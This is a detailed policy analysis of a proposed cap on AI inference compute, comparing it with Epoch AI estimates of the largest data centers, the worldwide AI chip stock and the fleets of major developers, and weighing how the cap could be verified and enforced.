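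Checking compliance would be very hard, because an inspector would need to know which computations influenced which. Ansari rated twenty methods of overseeing inference, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Some providers already authenticate the record of an agent's steps and tool calls, but they don't offer a version that outsiders could verify. Ansari estimates that hardware-backed certificates for each output are roughly five to ten years away. Even these might not reveal that a customer had split one task among several accounts or providers.

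Measuring the links between chips would not solve this, because text takes little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, an agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 1,600 bits per second. Ten million agents, enough to reach the cap, together produce 16 gigabits per second, which is below the threshold of 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty also has a test for whether chips are working jointly on a task, which suits agents better but requires knowing what the chips are doing.

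Limits on bandwidth work better against training than against inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes connecting groups of chips with links fast enough to carry users' text but slow enough to make a large training run take, for example, a hundred times longer. Agents that cooperate by exchanging text could still use these links freely.

#### Each model

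A cap on each model would count the combined compute of all copies of one set of weights, whoever was using them. The best reason for such a rule is that copies have the same faults, so whatever makes one misbehave could make ten million misbehave at once. The rule would also stop a developer from assembling a vast group of identical agents and claiming they were separate systems. The drawback is that it would limit any sufficiently popular chatbot, even if its conversations were all harmless and unrelated. At 10^13 FLOP/s per chat, a model would reach the cap with ten million simultaneous users.

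All four providers in Ansari's study already record the tokens in every request, and they list separately the tokens that a model uses to reason and those it can retrieve from an earlier calculation. A regulator could multiply the number of newly computed tokens by the FLOP per token if the developer disclosed how many parameters the model uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could play a similar role by tracking when spending on a model's inference passed a set level above the computing used to train it.

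These records depend on the provider's honesty, and Ansari found no method that would be adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Aguirre wants developers to estimate the energy used for each output, which could help check the records, but none of the providers Ansari studied offers such a measurement. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and nobody knows the copies' combined FLOP/s. The law would also need to define when two models count as the same, because otherwise a developer could retrain a model slightly and claim a new allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s.

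#### Each site

The executive order's reporting threshold covered machines in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department's proposal for carrying out the order dropped the single-data-center requirement and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2024), so two buildings with a fast enough connection would count as one cluster. The proposal also specified computing speeds "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled ratings on Nvidia's datasheets.

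A cap on each data center is probably the easiest version to verify. A site at the cap contains thousands of chips and usually draws tens of megawatts, so it is hard to hide. If the law limits capacity, an inspector only has to count the chips. In September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

If the law limited only the inference at a site, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking this at a data center's connection to the outside world, without monitoring each chip. Baker and colleagues describe power meters that could test whether the work a site declares adds up to the total it must have done. They warn that it will probably be possible to evade such technical methods until much more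 research is done, and that whistleblower programs are closer to ready.

Aguirre proposes enforcing the cap by giving each chip a fixed list of permitted connections. This would work almost like a cap on each data center, because it limits a cluster's size whether the cluster runs one task or serves a million separate users. It would heavily restrict ordinary services, because a cloud data center can exceed the cap while each of its customers stays far below it.

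A site rule would also do little to stop one task from running in several places. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out a similar weakness in limits on individual chips, which a developer could avoid by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones. A developer with several sites just below the cap could likewise split a task among agents at different sites, because the agents need to send each other only text.

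#### Each company

Applying the cap to a company's whole fleet would remove the benefit of spreading work over many sites or models. It would also limit how much AI labor any one organization could command, which addresses concerns about concentrated power as much as about dangerous systems. Aguirre's definitions don't require this rule, and it would restrict ordinary service more than the other options. A developer whose chats averaged 10^13 FLOP/s could serve ten million at a time across all its products, and would then have to turn away the next user or use a smaller model.

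Verification would rely on records of who has the chips. Aguirre notes that only a few firms design and manufacture them, so inspectors could identify most of the large owners from those firms' sales. But developers rent much of their capacity. If the law counted chips by owner, a cloud company could exceed the cap by serving many small customers. Counting by user would avoid this, but inspectors would need the rental contracts. The law would also have to treat subsidiaries and close partners as one company, or a developer could comply by dividing its chips among them on paper.

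Comparing the cap with a data center's capacity is exact only if the cap applies to each data center, and comparing it with a developer's fleet is exact only if it applies to each company. Both comparisons also assume that every chip counts toward the cap, whatever it is running. If the cap applies to each model or each connected system, these capacities give only the highest rate that one model or system could reach using all of those chips.

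## How does the cap compare with the largest data centers and with all AI chips in the world?

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center had about 15 times the capacity that the cap would allow under the 16-bit reading, and about 29 times under the 8-bit reading. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 add up to roughly 200 and 400 times the cap, respectively. The figures for single sites are fairly reliable, but the world total could be off by perhaps a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

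### The largest sites since 2024

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI, it reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, six months before Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*. That is within about 1% of the cap under the 16-bit reading and twice the cap under the 8-bit reading. Colossus 1 had doubled in size by the time the essay appeared, so the cap Aguirre proposed was half the capacity of the largest site at the time under the 16-bit reading, or a quarter under the 8-bit reading.

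The table shows how the record has moved since then.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
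| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 6.8 | 14 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 7.5 | 15 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 11 | 22 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 15 | 29 |

Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. Microsoft owns Fairwater Atlanta, Meta owns Prometheus, and Colossus 2 is SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis. The 16-bit column again assumes that every chip runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits.

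Colossus 2 is one of several data centers that far exceed the cap. In the ranking that Epoch AI published at the end of November 2026, Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, ranked second with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents (10 or 20 times the cap). New Carlisle followed with 818,000 (8 or 16 times). Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta each had about 770,000, which is more than seven times the cap even under the more generous reading.

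A "site" in these figures can include several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. Some of these sites might therefore count as several clusters under a law that defined a cluster by its network links. An owner can also link several campuses into one cluster, but Epoch AI considers this uncommon and says developers have done it only at smaller scales.

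### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Few owners publish the number of chips at a site, so Epoch AI usually estimates it from how much power the site can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains the first step, estimating the power. Researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They then study satellite images, permits and, for some sites, drone or thermal images. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and type of chillers and fans outside a building indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI calls this the site's IT power, which excludes the power used for cooling.

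The second half converts power into computing. Epoch AI multiplies the site's IT power by the operations per second that each watt delivers on the chips the owner buys most (TPUs for Google, for example). If the owner has disclosed the type and number of chips, the researchers use those instead.

The images also help show when a site opened. At a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI took colored smears over the cooling fans as a sign that the fans were spinning, and cars parked outside a building as further evidence that it was in use. At an Alibaba site near Beijing, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so the researchers concluded that those chillers were off, according to a copy of the site data that Globaia (2026) published.

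Colossus 2 is one of the better-documented data centers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks its construction from February 2025, when the land was cleared. By September 2025, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW). In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX later disclosed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing approximately 210 MW, which agreed with the images. A second cluster of 110,000 GB300s had been added by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by June. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the 440,000 chips equal 1,112,000 H100s. Epoch AI also checked that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generating capacity for about 900 MW.

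For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate, and the opening date within three months, 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. If Colossus 2's true capacity were the November estimate divided by 1.3, it would still be 11 or 22 times the cap.

### How many sites exceed the cap?

When Aguirre's essay appeared in March 2025, two of the sites that Epoch AI tracks exceeded the cap under the 16-bit reading: Colossus 1 and Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that OpenAI uses. Eight exceeded it under the 8-bit reading. By 11 June 2026, 24 sites exceeded the cap under the 16-bit reading and 33 under the 8-bit reading. Only one of the 24 is outside the United States, the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI has searched the US more thoroughly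 than other countries.

Some of these sites are too close to the cap to classify with confidence. Under the 16-bit reading, the number of sites above the cap would be 18 if every estimate were 1.5 times too high and 29 if every estimate were 1.5 times too low. For example, the June data put Lake Mariner, a site in New York state where Anthropic is a tenant, at 110,000 H100-equivalents, just over the cap. Epoch AI later lowered that figure to 59,000, then raised it to 293,000 when more chips came online at the end of October, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The same log shows two more Meta sites, at Aiken and Los Lunas, with 147,000 and 134,000 H100-equivalents by early November. Those two raise the count under the 16-bit reading to 26, and it is probably higher, because Epoch AI tracked 99 sites by the end of November.

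These counts exclude planned capacity that owners had not finished. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that eight more sites would pass the cap under the 16-bit reading by the end of the year, but its projections for large sites have often been too early. It expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100-equivalents in June, but the site reached that size in October. It expected Prometheus to reach a million by the start of October, but the site was still at 770,000 at the end of November. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa was projected to have nearly a million by mid-November, but it was not among the five largest sites at the end of that month, so it had at most about 769,000. Stargate Abilene reached its projected size on time, and Colossus 2 was about two weeks early.

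Projections also depend on guesses about which chips an owner will install. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Cedar Rapids' planned final size from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, because it now expects a mix of about 197,000 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s. With that mix, the site would have 45 times the capacity the cap allows under the 8-bit reading, but only 13 times under the 16-bit reading, because Rubin chips are comparatively slow at 16 bits.

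### The largest sites in China

No Chinese site with a published Epoch AI estimate had reached the cap under the 16-bit reading by early November 2026. The largest appears to be Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
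| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 MW | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 MW | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Even under the 8-bit reading, only Horinger is clearly over the cap. Wuhu and Ulanqab are within about 5% of the cap, well inside the margin of error. Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared the two in early November, and less than 6% after Colossus 2 grew again. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in December 2026, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100-equivalents, just over the cap under the 16-bit reading. A further building would raise the total to 141,000 in early 2028.

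The estimates for China are also less reliable, because the researchers are less sure which chips the sites contain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would have put it over the cap under both readings. A month later, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* listed 32,000. The drop is probably because Epoch AI now assumes that the site runs on H20s, the slower chips that Nvidia made for sale in China under US export rules. In November, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the Wuhu site's power by 1% but cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. It had thought the site used only Ascend 910Cs, but concluded that it held H20s and several kinds of Huawei chip.

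These revisions also affect enforcement. Zhangbei draws as much power as Horinger but has less than half the capacity. Dividing a site's IT power by its multiple of the cap gives the power a site exactly at the cap would need with the same chips. Under the 16-bit reading, that is about 85 MW with the mostly Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, 130 MW with New Carlisle's Trainiums, 210 MW with Horinger's Ascends and 540 MW with Zhangbei's H20s. An inspector who saw only a site's power supply could therefore misjudge its computing speed by a factor of six. Satellite images can show that Colossus 2 is far over the cap. To tell whether a site of 100 or 200 MW is over it, an inspector would have to go inside or see the purchase records.

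### All AI chips in the world

The sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only part of the world's AI chips, so its researchers estimate the total from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they do this for Nvidia, the largest seller. They take Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and split it among chip types using remarks in earnings reports. They then divide the revenue from each type by an estimated price to get the number of chips. They can check the result against Nvidia's own statements about how many Hopper and Blackwell chips it has shipped.

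Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from all the chip makers Epoch tracks. The cap is about 1/200 of that total under the 16-bit reading and 1/400 under the 8-bit reading. Not all of those chips were running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two.

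Sales have continued to grow through 2026, and Epoch AI's published numbers allow a rough estimate of the total by the end of September. The total rose by about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a doubling time of nine months for newly sold capacity, so sales grow by about 26% each quarter. At that rate, makers would have sold about 5, 6.3 and 8 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 31 million by the end of June and 39 million by the end of September. The cap would then have fallen to about 1/390 of the capacity of all AI chips sold under the 16-bit reading, and 1/780 under the 8-bit reading.

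| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Number of caps, 16-bit | Number of caps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 120–160 | 240–320 |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 200 | 400 |
| Sold by June 2026 (extrapolated) | 31 million | 310 | 620 |
| Sold by September 2026 (extrapolated) | 39 million | 390 | 780 |

The site data gives some support to the extrapolation. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracked sites held 44% of global AI computing capacity. Globaia's copy of the data, which fills in values between observation dates, gives those sites a total of 13.9 million H100-equivalents at the start of that month. Dividing by 0.44 gives a global total of about 32 million. Epoch AI allowed three months between sale and operation when it made the same kind of comparison in the spring, so the 32 million should correspond to chips sold by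 about June, for which the extrapolation gives 31 million. The extrapolation is therefore close to Epoch AI's own total, but this is not independent evidence that the total is right, because the 44% presumably rests on the same sales data.

According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 20 times the cap if the cap counts 16-bit operations, or 40 times if it counts 8-bit operations.

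Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If those shares applied to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, the US had about 14 million and China about 2 million. China's total would have been around 20 times the cap under the 16-bit reading, even though none of its known sites reached the cap.

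### How certain is the total?

Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for each type of chip mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the total were off by that much, the 20 million could be from 13 to 30 million, and the cap would be between 1/130 and 1/300 of the computing power of the chips sold under the 16-bit reading (1/260 to 1/590 under the 8-bit reading). The range for the total is probably narrower, since an overestimate for one maker can offset an underestimate for another.

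Past revisions show how large the errors can be. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers cut their estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after a disclosure from Amazon. At 1.5 Trainium2s per H100, the difference is roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents, or seven times the cap under the 16-bit reading. Two months earlier, they had raised their estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% after learning that Google moved to newer chips faster than they had assumed. Both changes are small relative to a world total of 20 million, though large for a single company's chips.

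The total overstates running capacity because chips are sold before they start operating, and the length of this delay is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. But the full delay can be longer, because a chip maker may book a sale before the chip reaches a data center, for instance when it sells to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI therefore gives 12 million as well as 16 million.

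The total also includes retired chips, because Epoch AI does not subtract them, but this probably inflates it only slightly. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity sold by the end of that year was at most a year old. Even if owners had scrapped half of the older capacity, the total would be about 17 million instead of 20 million.

But the count leaves out some chip designers, which lowers its total. Epoch AI includes chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which it believes account for the large majority of capacity. It omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these two make far fewer than Google and Amazon. It also omits OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, which Broadcom began to ship in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024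 for the rest, but earlier sales were tiny by present standards.

None of these problems could change the order of magnitude. The lowest plausible figure for chips running at the end of 2025 is perhaps 8 million H100-equivalents (12 million divided by 1.5), which is still about 80 times the cap under the 16-bit reading. The choice of number format matters about as much as all the other uncertainties.

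### A limit on each system does not limit the total

Aguirre's cap limits the speed of each AI system, but not the number of systems. The chips running at the end of 2025 could have powered 120 to 160 systems exactly at the cap under the 16-bit reading, or 240 to 320 under the 8-bit reading. The extrapolated total for September 2026 would be enough for about 390 (16-bit) or 780 (8-bit) once all the chips were in operation. Colossus 2 alone could house 14 (16-bit) or 29 (8-bit). If the law applied to each connected system, chip owners could legally use every AI chip in the world at full speed as long as no single system exceeded 10^20 FLOP/s.

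This is not a problem if the danger comes from one very powerful system, which is Aguirre's main concern. But it means the cap would do little about risks that grow with the total amount of AI in use, such as the replacement of human workers or misuse by many people at once. The counts above assume that the systems are unconnected, because the cap would treat connected systems as one.

A cap on each site would be far more disruptive, at least at first. In June 2026, the 24 sites over the cap under the 16-bit reading had a combined capacity of about 6.7 million H100-equivalents. If the law had allowed each site only 101,000, their owners would have had to shut down or move about 4.3 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. Under the 8-bit reading, 33 sites would have been over the cap, and their owners would have had to shut down or move about 5.7 million out of 7.4 million, or 77%.

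The owners would then have a strong reason to build more and smaller sites. About 200 sites with 101,000 H100-equivalents each could hold every AI chip sold by the end of 2025, or about 400 sites if the cap counts 8-bit operations. Each would draw roughly 100 to 200 MW with current chips, about as much as many existing data centers. A site rule would therefore raise the cost of a large fleet by requiring more land, power connections and staff, but it would not limit the fleet's size.

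## How does the cap compare with the fleets of the major AI developers?

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing capacity each had 6 to 17 times as much as the cap would allow under the 16-bit reading, or 12 to 35 times as much under the 8-bit reading. These multiples use estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which count every accelerator a developer uses for research, training or inference, whether owned or rented.

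| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 (12–22) | 35 (25–43) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16 (10–25) | 31 (20–50) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 (8–17) | 24 (17–34) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10 (6–16) | 20 (12–32) |
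| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6 (5–7) | 12 (11–14) |

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and SpaceXAI makes Grok. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of larger companies, so their rows show only the share of the parent company's chips that Epoch AI thinks they use. Epoch AI runs a model of each fleet many times with different plausible inputs (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The central figure is the median result, and the interval contains the middle 90% of results.

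The five fleets add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 61 times the cap under the 16-bit reading and 121 times under the 8-bit reading. They were far smaller two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet was 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, within about 2% of the cap under the 16-bit reading and twice the cap under the 8-bit reading. By the end of 2024, less than three months before Aguirre published his proposal, it had grown to 386,000, or about 4 times the cap under the 16-bit reading and 8 times under the 8-bit reading.

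### How Epoch AI estimates a fleet

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch converts those figures into numbers of chips.

The first step is to correct OpenAI's power figure. OpenAI rounds to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true number could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only the equipment. If it covers the whole building, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a small allowance for other errors, the median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 MW.

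Epoch AI then estimates which chips draw that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches the mix Nvidia sold about a quarter earlier, to allow for delivery and installation. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s.

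Finally, the researchers divide each share of the power by the power one chip needs, including its part of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated three H100-generation chips for roughly every two newer Blackwell chips. That mix averages 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and multiplying by 1,950 MW gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. The median is a little lower, at 1.74 million, probably because the fleet still contained some A100s, which do less work per watt.

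As a check, Epoch AI estimated the fleet from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that by typical rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result. The largest remaining uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by "1.9 GW". If it meant the power of whole buildings, its fleet was only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 10 and 20 caps.

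The estimate for Anthropic also starts from power, but its source is weaker because the figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its own investors. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing per watt than the rest of the fleet. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Two Amazon sites that probably served Anthropic together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips as well, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

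For Google and Meta, Epoch AI knows more about the parent company than about its AI division. It estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also serves Gemini to business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents in total. Neither percentage comes from Google, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that DeepMind's share was anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the running chips.

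Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running, but it uses some of them to choose the posts and advertisements shown on its social networks. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running chips (range 33% to 81%) to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds a small amount for rented chips. It calls the result "pretty rough", and its evidence for the split includes analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast. SpaceXAI's fleet is the easiest to estimate because most of it was in two known data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Even so, the median in Epoch AI's documentation is 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in the table.

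### How much of each fleet serves users?

Aguirre's cap limits inference, so a legislature might exclude chips used to train models and test ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D. Half of OpenAI's year-end fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, so its inference fleet is about 9 times the cap at 16-bit precision and 17 times at 8-bit precision.

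Other sources suggest different shares for inference. In an analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI assigned 40% of OpenAI's computing to inference, which would mean 7 or 14 caps. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's inference spending with Microsoft at $5.02 billion in the first half of 2025. If OpenAI's cloud spending rose during the year, the first half accounted for less than half of the $16.3 billion annual total, so inference took more than 60% of first-half spending. The same share of the year-end fleet would be at least 11 or 21 caps. But earlier press reports put the cost of inference at about half the leaked figure, so the even split is a reasonable middle estimate.

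Inference took a smaller share in 2024. According to Epoch AI, press reports indicate that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research computing, so inference was 31% of the total. If the same share of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024 served users, that fleet was about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.2 caps under the 16-bit reading and 2.4 under the other. OpenAI's service to users was therefore close to the cap under the 16-bit reading shortly before Aguirre proposed it.

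Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to calculations from its IPO prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free use of Claude took at most another 7%, up from 5%. If the combined share at the end of 2025 was between those of the two periods, 34% to 49% of the fleet was serving users. That is 400,000 to 580,000 H100-equivalents, or 4–6 caps under the 16-bit reading and 8–12 under the 8-bit reading. The percentages are shares of spending, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips.

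Google doesn't publish such a split. Epoch AI's 35% of the cloud half is all inference for business customers and comes to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 and 12 caps. The Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google's search results would add to that. Epoch AI also reads Google's research spending as weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research alone. Together, these two uses would take up DeepMind's whole fleet, leaving nothing for consumers, so at least one of the two figures or the fleet total must be off.

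Epoch AI does not give the share of compute that Meta and SpaceXAI use for inference. Meta would have fit under the cap only if it used at most about 10% of its division's fleet for inference under the 16-bit reading, or 5% under the 8-bit reading. For SpaceXAI, the limits would be 16% and 8%.

Counting only the serving fleet also underestimates how much inference a developer does. Anthropic's research spending includes its internal use of Claude, which is inference even though no customer sees the output. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to practice problems and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is inference too, so a legislature that excluded "training" would have to decide whether the exclusion covers them.

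### Models that cloud companies host

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies, which run copies in their own data centers. Epoch AI tries to leave these copies out of OpenAI's fleet but includes them in Anthropic's, because the two developers had different contracts. Anthropic pays for the computing, records all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a share. OpenAI didn't pay for the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and until 2026 it received 20% of the revenue.

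Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that including Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models would add perhaps 25% to OpenAI's computing, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents, with an upper bound of 50%. At 25%, the total serving OpenAI's models at the end of 2025 would rise from 870,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.3 million, which is 13 times the cap under the 16-bit reading and 26 times under the 8-bit reading.

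Anthropic's total already includes the copies of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host. These copies make up roughly 10% of the total, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. They alone slightly exceeded the cap under the 16-bit reading.

### The fleets in late 2026

Epoch AI has not published a formal forecast of any developer's fleet for the end of 2026, so the figures below are much less certain than those for 2025.

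| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2026 (forecast) | 5.2–7.0 million | 51–69 | 103–139 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 (estimate) | 1.7–2.0 million | 17–20 | 33–40 |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 (forecast) | 2.5–5.2 million | 25–51 | 50–103 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2026 (forecast) | 0.5–1.5 million | 5–15 | 10–30 |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects this to more than triple OpenAI's capacity, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. In May it thought a fourfold increase was likely. These two growth rates give the range in the table. OpenAI's largest announcements concern later years. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB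 Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus in August from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The campus would have more than five times the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but it can have added little, if anything, to the fleet in 2026.

Anthropic's largest known addition came from a competitor, SpaceXAI. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents (3 or 6 caps), and part of Colossus 2. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Adding Colossus 1 and the growth at New Carlisle to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025 gives about 1.7 million. Anthropic's spending suggests a slightly higher total, about 2 million, if its fleet grew in proportion to its computing bill. That bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter,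 according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, compared with about $3.4 billion in the first.

Anthropic has since expanded its rental from SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware reports that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Google has agreed to pay SpaceXAI $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $3.1 billion would rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 times the cap at 16-bit precision and 19 times at 8-bit. With the later growth at New Carlisle, Anthropic's fleet would reach at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This excludes new capacity from Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, because the prospectus doesn't give chip counts for it. Epoch AI cites higher outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for Anthropic, which would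 be 4.3 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents if computing power per watt stayed at its 2025 level.

SpaceXAI's own fleet excludes the chips it rents out. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites total about 1.75 million H100-equivalents at the end of November. If Anthropic takes 940,000 of these, Google 280,000 and a startup called Reflection AI perhaps 50,000, SpaceXAI keeps around 500,000, less than it had a year before. Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes a schedule that Musk posted in September, which would put 990,000 Blackwell chips in Colossus 2 by the end of November. SpaceXAI would then keep more, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

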